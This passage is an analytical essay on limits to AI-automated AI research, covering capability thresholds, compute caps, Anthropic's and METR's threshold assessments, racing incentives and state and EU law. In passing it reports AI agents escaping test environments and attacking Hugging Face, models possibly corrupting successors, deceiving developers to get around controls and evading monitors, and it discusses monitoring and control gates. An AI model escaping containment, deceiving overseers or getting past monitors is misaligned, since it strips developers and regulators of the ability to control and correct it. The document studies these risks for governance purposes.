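OpenAI proposed a different approach in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, wants companies to share a measure called perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

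Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A developer can measure it throughout training with little compute, and unlike a time horizon, it doesn't require anyone to invent tasks that take people months.

Perplexity fits OpenAI's purpose fairly well, because models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first safety check would concern whether people can monitor the model. But perplexity is a poor measure of abilities that come from later training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a model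 could become dangerous while its score stayed the same. Scores are also comparable only if companies use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into pieces.

The proposal does not specify the first cutoff or the evidence that would satisfy the monitoring check. It is also unclear whether "relative to people" includes people working with AI, who can already do more than people without it. The limits would rise as human abilities grow, so if OpenAI counts the gains from AI, better AI would raise the limits.

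### Compute and expected harm

Compute is easier to measure than ability. Until it recently rewrote its policy, Anthropic used a mixture of the two to schedule safety tests. The October 2024 version required full testing whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold. If progress became five times as fast, that would take about six weeks, so the tests would automatically come more often. But measuring effective compute requires estimating how much algorithms have improved, and such estimates are very uncertain.

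A cap on raw compute avoids this problem, but gets weaker every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set. The cap would also restrict large but harmless models, such as weather models, as much as dangerous ones.

A cap on compute would also be least effective where the argument for it is strongest. If AI researchers can easily make up for scarce compute, an intelligence explosion on existing chips is more likely, and a cap would do little to stop it. If they can't, a cap would slow research considerably, but limited compute would have held back an explosion even without the cap. A cap could still be useful then, because without one, ordinary growth in compute might still produce an uncontrollable system, though more slowly than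 an explosion would.

Clymer and colleagues use compute to define a danger level rather than a cap. AI reaches that level when agents could acquire catastrophic abilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the training compute of leading developers at the time and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By catastrophic they mean able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The compute condition is so loose that AI could meet the definition even if nobody had enough chips to carry out the process. At the current rate of tripling each year, leading developers would need about four years to increase their compute 100-fold.

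A limit based on expected harm would be the most direct, because harm is what people want to prevent. Expected harm is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A rule could forbid any system with an expected toll of more than 1,000 deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a system would break that rule if its chance of causing human extinction were above 1 in 8 million. Almost everyone who takes the risk seriously would say that current research already breaks the rule, and many sceptics would say it never will. This is the same disagreement as the one about premise 4, and the rule would not resolve it.

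OpenAI and Google therefore consider harm at an earlier stage, first working out how AI could lead to severe harm and then setting thresholds for the abilities it would need. Testers then know which abilities to look for, but the thresholds are only as good as the list of routes to harm. OpenAI also requires that a tracked risk be measurable, but critics of its self-improvement threshold mainly complain that nobody can measure it.

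### Limits on the research loop

A limit could also apply to the process of self-improvement. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a red line against any AI improving itself or another AI "without explicit human approval and assistance". Clymer and colleagues quote this proposal and point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

Read literally, the red line is broad enough to cover a program that automatically tunes a speech recogniser, because the program improves another AI system. Someone would have to approve its changes. The red line also calls for human "assistance", and it is doubtful that a manager who only clicks a button to approve a change has assisted. If the scientists meant that people must contribute to the research, their rule forbids full automation even where people approve every step.

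Clymer and colleagues set their threshold for automation at the point where a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. They describe this as automating "most" research, but the threshold is lower than that suggests, because if AI doubled everyone's output, giving it up would reduce output as much as losing half the staff. Most estimates of the productivity uplift at Anthropic are already twofold or more.

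A low threshold is reasonable because Clymer and colleagues want it to prompt preparation, not a halt. By the time a company reaches the threshold, they think staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models, and have tools that detect agents misusing compute. These measures are far less burdensome than stopping research, so a threshold that turns out to be too early does less damage.

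A Chinese proposal goes into more detail about the loop itself. The *Economic Observer*'s *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), or "When AI starts building itself", criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating models' abilities and catastrophic risks without breaking the research loop into parts. It suggests five levels:

| Level | What AI does | What the rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
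| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development, the highest security, and joint international assessment of every experiment |

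Alongside the levels, four "gates" would restrict an AI's permission to modify itself, control its access to important resources, stop one system from carrying out and judging the same work, and require human approval of every major change. Having a different system judge the work is especially useful because a system that grades its own successor could pass on its own flaws. But two copies of the same model might not be separate enough, since they share blind spots.

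The levels describe the work a model is doing, so the same model could help an engineer at level 1 and test its own hypotheses at level 3. Rules of this kind therefore restrict how a developer uses its own model. They address premise 5, because they apply before release. They don't address Yudkowsky and Soares's fear that one large training run designed entirely by people could produce a dangerous system, because such a run could stay at level 1.

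The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is still looking for suitable thresholds through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It expects self-improvement to emerge from many small gains in models, tools and the systems that connect agents, rather than from one breakthrough. It sees no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

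It is better to set a limit on a model and its access together than on the model alone, since a system's danger depends on its access as well as its skill. A model that is only allowed to suggest changes to training code is less dangerous than the same model with permission to start large training runs and replace the version in use. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI already works this way. It requires extensive access to sensitive assets and heavy reliance on the system, but only a "moderate capacity" for acting independently and deceptively.

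### Drawing a line across a gradual change

A common objection to all of these limits is that AI takes over research gradually, so any line between ordinary research and recursive self-improvement seems arbitrary.

Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but a town that refused to choose a number would have no limit. A line can be useful if it falls in roughly the right region and everyone knows where it is. The gradual change even helps, because a company can tell when it is approaching the line and prepare.

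However, governments set speed limits using evidence from many crashes, and can adjust them when the evidence changes. Nobody has comparable evidence about where people would lose control of AI, so a capability limit could be far too high or too low. A speeding driver can also slow down, whereas a company that discovers it has passed a capability limit already has the model. These are reasons to set the limit early and let people raise it as evidence accumulates, but they don't show that having no limit would be safer.

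The objection is more damaging to limits that rely on human approval. If agents propose 400 changes a day and one person must approve each of them, that person has 72 seconds per change in an eight-hour day. A company could comply with the rule by hiring someone to approve everything, and research would go almost as fast as it would without a reviewer.

A better rule would count a change as approved only if the person approving it understands it. The rule could require approvers to explain what a change does and why it is safe, without asking the AI that proposed it. Inspectors could also plant faulty changes among the real ones and count how many the approvers catch. An approver who missed most of them would not satisfy the rule. Research could then go no faster than people could check it, which would also prevent the situation that premise 2 describes. But a company would lose much of the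 speed it hoped to gain from automation.

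## Whether anyone can tell that a limit has been crossed

A limit takes effect only when somebody decides that a company has reached it. Anthropic spent much of 2026 close to its threshold for AI research. It counts the threshold as crossed if progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. By November, the company and its reviewers disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold.

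### From February to November

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

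METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. In the new version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but it might also have cleared a more dangerous model on the same weak evidence.

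According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next Risk Report, published that August, rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before. This was because the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that the tests no longer showed how capable the models were.

The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators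 implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

"Not yet" fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out the most important doubt, so a reader of the public version could reasonably have concluded that the company was safely below its threshold.

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again rated the risk as low. It said that the model was well below the company's researchers in ability and that its effect on the speed of research was "in line with current trends". METR's outside tests were consistent with this assessment. But a model that is on trend can still take a company over a limit on research speed if the trend is heading past that limit.

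The published estimates kept rising during the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more in late September and later at about 1.7, before METR estimated it at 1.9 in November.

Four statements about the threshold followed within about a week. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A day later, Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without treating the threshold as met. Mowshowitz objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), although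 he agreed with the company's judgements about biological weapons and, tentatively, about misalignment.

Anthropic's November statements are only just consistent with each other. The policy counts a doubling that the company observes "or expects", so if Anthropic had thought a doubling was likely within weeks, it would arguably have met the threshold already. But Anthropic said only that this "may" happen. METR's two findings are also compatible, because it calls the threshold an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low.

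### What Anthropic must do once the limit is met

Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to stop when it crosses the threshold. It sets out plans to protect its models against the most capable attackers, log all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for problems, and systematically test Claude's behavior. Some of these plans come from a separate roadmap, whose contents Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

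A model that crosses the threshold also counts as "highly capable" under the policy, which requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

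The policy also requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much from the public version that readers can't properly assess the risk. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports without this requirement, so declaring the threshold crossed in November might have changed little inside the company. It would have mattered more to governments and competitors, who would have had an official statement that dramatic self-improvement was probably beginning.

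### How sure a company has to be

Current methods cannot distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow roughly a bell curve on a ratio scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A limit therefore needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear.

Suppose a measurement of acceleration is about as precise as METR's estimate, with a 5% chance that the true acceleration is more than 1.4 times the measured one and a 5% chance that the measured one is more than 1.4 times the true one. The same limit of 2 would then apply at very different points, depending on the rule.

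| Rule | Measured acceleration at which the limit applies |
|---|---|
| Act unless 95% sure that progress has not doubled | 1.4 |
| Act when progress has more likely than not doubled | 2 |
| Act only when 95% sure that progress has doubled | 2.8 |

Depending on which of these rules is applied, a measured 1.9 is well past the limit, just short of it, or far below it. People who agreed about the data could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

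Anthropic's policy used to be closer to the strictest rule. The October 2024 version required the company to make a positive case that its models were far enough from each threshold. The July 2026 version counts the AI research threshold as met "if we determine" that it is. Anthropic must still explain in its Risk Reports whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, but uncertainty no longer counts as clearly against continuing.

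The strict rule would produce more false alarms, which matter less if they trigger a minor response, such as an outside review, than if they halt training. A company could therefore use the strict rule to decide when to call in reviewers and require more certainty before it stopped training.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test of ability is better at showing that a model is below a limit than that it is above one. If a model fails well-designed one-day research tasks, it probably can't replace a research team. If it passes them, it might be able to do a month's work, or it might only be good at one-day tasks. Once models pass nearly every test, a company loses its easiest way to show that a model is below the limit.

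When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, only five of the 228 tasks in its older set would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR called measurements in this range "unstable". If a model solved three of those five tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

METR has since added harder tasks, but they are expensive to make. An evaluator can measure how hard a task is by paying skilled people to do it. For 50 tasks that each take 32 hours, with two people attempting each one, that comes to 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. At $150 an hour, the figure Chen and colleagues used for an experienced safety researcher, the attempts alone would cost $480,000.

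At the current rate of growth, the best public models' time horizon will pass 32 hours in less than a month. A longer horizon requires tasks that take people proportionally longer, so the cost of measuring people's performance on 50 suitable tasks would grow about tenfold a year. At the proposed limit of a two-month time horizon, these measurements would take 33,000 hours and cost about $5 million.

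Frontier developers could easily afford this, but a two-month project would still take a person two months, and in that time the models' horizon would grow by almost half. Many people would also give up or take another job, and if only the fastest finished, the tasks would look easier than they are. Evaluators can instead ask experts to estimate how long a task would take, which is much cheaper but less reliable.

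Kinniment and colleagues have concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Time horizons also have limits as a measure that better tasks wouldn't remove. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks of that length, so it could be far too unreliable to do such work without supervision.

As evaluators run out of tests, they depend more on what the company tells them. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release, it found the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks that a computer can check. It based this mainly on the model's performance on one task about training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

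### Twice as fast on which scale

A speed limit avoids some of these problems because it depends on the rate of progress, not on any particular ability. But it needs a scale on which to measure progress, and Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A driver who covers twice as many kilometres in an hour is going twice as fast because every kilometre is the same length, but nobody knows whether ten points on an AI index represent the same amount of progress at the bottom as at the top.

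Suppose a company's best model has a time horizon of 1 hour, a year later 4 hours, and a year after that 16 hours. The time horizon grew by 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second, so progress became four times as fast if it is measured in hours. But the time horizon doubled twice in each year, so progress didn't accelerate at all if it is measured in doublings. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and the models' scores can't show which scale is right.

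Indexes that combine many benchmarks have the same problem. Their scores depend on which tests they include and on the statistical model that puts those tests on one scale. If newer tests separate the latest models more widely than older tests separated earlier models, progress seems to accelerate. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark data gave figures ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, partly because of such choices.

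A speed limit can still be meaningful despite this objection, because the people who write the rule can choose its unit. Anthropic's policy explains a doubling of progress in terms of effective compute. That unit is definite, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it from test scores, using the past relation between scores and compute. If gaining a point on a test has since become harder or easier, the inferred pace of progress will be wrong.

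A company could avoid much of this by fixing a level of performance and measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. If the required compute used to fall by two-thirds each year and now falls by eight-ninths, the rate of software progress has doubled, because two successive falls of two-thirds make a fall of eight-ninths. This comparison is sound at that level of performance because compute is measured in equal units. However, it would miss new abilities that the old models couldn't reach with any affordable amount of compute, which are the ones people worry about most.

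### Separating automation from compute and staff

Anthropic's threshold depends on what caused progress to speed up, which even a perfect measurement of speed wouldn't show. Suppose a company used to increase its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms threefold each year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. This year, compute grows fivefold and efficiency eightfold, for a 40-fold gain. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast. If efficiency had still grown only threefold, the extra compute alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast.

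The rest comes from better software, but AI did not necessarily produce the improvements. The company may also have hired more people, bought more chips for experiments or found an unusually good idea. A single large investment in compute could speed up progress for a year and then stop helping, whereas an improvement caused by automation may lead to others.

Under the policy, automation only has to be a "plausible" explanation for a substantial part of the doubling. This low standard is sensible, because proving that AI was responsible might take years. But people differ about what is plausible, so the result depends on whom Anthropic asks.

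It would help to run an experiment in which a company gives each new model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest, then compares what the two groups get done. This could measure whether a better model shortens the work on the next one, which is the effect that makes self-improvement recursive. It would be less disruptive than a trial in which people have to work without AI, because the teams that wait would still have the previous model. The experiment would probably miss some of the benefit, because teams share code and ideas and some advantages of a new model take longer than a few weeks to show.

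### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They report the decision to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

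The rule on outside review is partly circular, because it requires review only for reports on highly capable models, and a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. If the company wrongly concludes that it hasn't, the rule doesn't require an outside review. The trust can request one whatever the company concludes, which partly fixes this. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

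Anthropic invited METR to investigate anyway, and the policy has other protections against a biased decision. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The trust approves the outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

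Reviewers can still judge only what they see and publish only what the company allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's terms differed between the three projects it published in the autumn.

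| METR's work | What METR had access to | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report on misalignment | The internal report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Review of the August report on AI research, and assessment of acceleration | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
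| Test of Mythos 5.2 before release | The model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit the summary |

Anthropic has a plausible reason for redacting so much of METR's assessment of acceleration. Publishing details of how AI accelerates research could help a less careful company do the same, which could bring the danger closer. But the redactions also make it harder for outsiders to tell if a company is wrong about whether it has crossed its own threshold.

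However, readers can learn the verdict without seeing the details. METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, although the company had not said so. An evaluator could also state a probability that the company has crossed its limit, which would reveal few secrets and let outsiders check over time whether the evaluator's judgements were reliable. Legislators could see the evidence without making it public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give Congress the unredacted assessment.

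Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Measuring automation directly

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to infer what happens inside a company from the models it produces. A company could also record how far AI has taken over its research by tracking how researchers divide their time between doing work, directing agents and checking results, and how it splits its research budget between people and AI. It could also count the tasks that agents finish without help.

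Some of these figures are already public. OpenAI has published how many workdays of effort its agents supply for each day of human work, and Anthropic has reported the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Companies choose which figures to release and define them differently, so outsiders can't compare companies. A common set of definitions would fix that, and an outside evaluator could check the records. In its May review, METR asked Anthropic for a larger survey with more detailed answers, and for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

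These measures can't show whether progress has doubled, because a company might automate a lot of work that makes little difference. But they can show whether people still understand the research, which a speed limit misses. A company could record what share of code changes a person has read and can explain, how long serious flaws go unnoticed, and how often agents break rules or get past a monitor. If AI did more of the work each month while people examined less of it, that would be evidence for premise 2, even if progress were no faster.

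Companies could also say in advance what results would change their minds. Mowshowitz complains that in each assessment Anthropic finds that its numbers have gone up somewhat, and then decides whether the new model crosses a threshold. He wants to know what higher numbers would have crossed its threshold for biological weapons, and the same question applies to AI research. Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It could avoid the first problem by naming results that would be enough to cross the threshold, without promising that nothing else would.

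### Leaving a margin

If nobody can tell exactly when a company reaches a limit, the company can leave a margin and act before reaching it. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that its tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. The company dropped the figure in 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be.

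A fixed buffer also lasts for less time as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. It lasts about five months if progress is twice as fast, and about two months if it is five times as fast. A margin defined in time would be better, because it would always leave the company long enough to test a model, get an outside opinion and act on it.

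Determining whether a limit has been crossed currently takes months. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later. If the pace of progress doubles over a year and a review takes four months, a company that wants the result by the time the pace has doubled must start the review when the pace is about 1.6 times its starting level.

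Allowing for measurement error as well would lower the starting point to about 1.1, which is barely distinguishable from ordinary progress. A company that halted at that point would do so almost immediately, and perhaps unnecessarily. It makes more sense for the response to grow with the evidence. The company could start keeping better records and commission an outside review at the first credible sign of acceleration, restrict what agents may change without approval as the estimates rise, and stop training more capable models if it could no longer show that it was below the limit.

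Anthropic's policy says it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for less demanding safeguards. The policy had such a threshold, for entry-level research, until the February 2026 rewrite removed it.

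## Enforcement by companies and national law

Most limits on AI research by AI are companies' promises about their own conduct. A company that finds it has reached a limit still has to act on it, and outsiders can hold it to its promise only where a law makes that promise binding.

### Promises that companies can revise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for dangers in biology and computer security, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that none tested it for self-improvement.

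The companies can also rewrite their policies, as Anthropic has done several times. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but competitors and governments can't rely on a promise if the company may change it when it becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk". Even with these conditions, a less careful rival can influence how careful OpenAI is.

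The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But every system that might escape its developer's control adds its own risk. If each of two companies independently has a 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls on each frontier model, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes what the team and auditor find. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns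 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

### Why a careful company might continue

A company can believe that its next model is dangerous and still lose by stopping. Suppose two companies have reached a limit, and the market for their next models is worth $100 billion. They split it equally if they both stop or both continue. If only one continues, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. A disaster would leave both with nothing, and the chance of a disaster is zero if both stop, 20% if one continues and 40% if both continue. The table shows what each company can expect on average, in billions of dollars.

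| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 16, B: 64 |
| **A continues** | A: 64, B: 16 | A: 30, B: 30 |

Whatever B does, A is $14 billion better off if it continues, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and expect $30 billion each, although they could have had $50 billion each if both had stopped. If two companies always create twice the risk of one, A would stop on its own only if it thought the risk from one company was above 37.5%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so a risk worth taking for both companies can be intolerable for the public.

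A penalty would change the result if it cost the company more than $14 billion on average. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be above $28 billion. Alternatively, each company could agree to stop if the other does, provided that each can check that the other has stopped. Each would then choose between $50 billion and $30 billion. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause under similar conditions.

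However, competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Companies have also been less reckless than the table implies. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. A short delay sets a company back much less than a halt, and a careless company can lose staff and customers. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this pressure is strong. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested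 in those practices.

This pressure probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom but objects to letting the company winning the race set the rules. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the law reaches

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can change its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that makes a strict promise therefore risks a fine for breaking it, which it could avoid by not making the promise.

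The California law covers internal deployment. A company's policy must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures someone, though the definition also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

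New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety policies and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Legislators based the final text largely on California's law, so it should cover internal deployment in much the same way.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A yearly audit is slow compared with the pace of AI development, since Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 within about seven months.

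The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating capability. It imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Separate parts of the act restrict particular uses. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

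The act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the act does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

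The Commission can reasonably reply that the act also requires providers of the most capable models to address systemic risks that stem from their "development". That word would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. But this reply is strongest for a model that the company eventually sells in Europe. A company that kept its best AI system for doing research in an American laboratory and never sold it would have a much stronger case for exemption.

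| Law | What it regulates | Does it cover internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure, and whether a company follows its own policy | Yes, through the policy and reports to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly disclosure | Much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure, with annual audits from 2028 | An audit could, if it includes internal models |
| EU, AI Act | The most capable models, and separately some uses | Disputed before release |

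None of these laws sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop. In the two-company example, a $1 million fine would have to be 14,000 times larger to change either company's decision. A European fine on a company with $100 billion in revenue could reach $3 billion, which is still too small. The Commission's strongest power is to exclude a company from the European market, which might cost the company more than a fine, but only once it had something to sell.

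### Four rules for the research process

Clymer and colleagues proposed rules for the period before release. Their four recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups in several countries.

The first recommendation is that developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, even when AI does much of this work. Staff would inspect training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage, and would not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they had a compelling reason to trust it. Anthropic would therefore have to justify using Claude to review code that Claude wrote. The rule is hard to enforce because inspectors have to question staff to find out whether they understand a document, which is harder than checking that the document exists.

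Developers should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring, limits on the compute available to each experiment, and a plan for restricting agents or shutting them down. Compute misuse is easier to audit, because a company can check the work its chips do against a list of approved jobs. If 1% of the work on a cluster of 100,000 chips had no approved purpose, that would equal 1,000 chips running all the time. But these records show only which job used the chips. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be running, so a compute log alone would not have revealed what they were doing.

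The third recommendation is that companies quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. A government could test those models continuously and interview technical staff. Clymer and colleagues add that it might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Without them, officials could learn that a company was about to do something disastrous and be unable to stop it.

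Finally, developers should have security good enough to stop both their own AI systems and highly capable attackers from taking the software. This would prevent a stolen or escaped model from improving itself elsewhere, but leading companies would need years to achieve it.

The proposal is not binding, and Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". To make them enforceable, a legislature would have to turn them into legal duties with penalties. Time is short, because most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and AI at Anthropic has probably already reached the lower of the two thresholds.

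### Inspectors inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would see as much as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

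Inspectors of this kind address premise 5, that harm can begin before release. Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests would also come too late if a model had already corrupted its successor.

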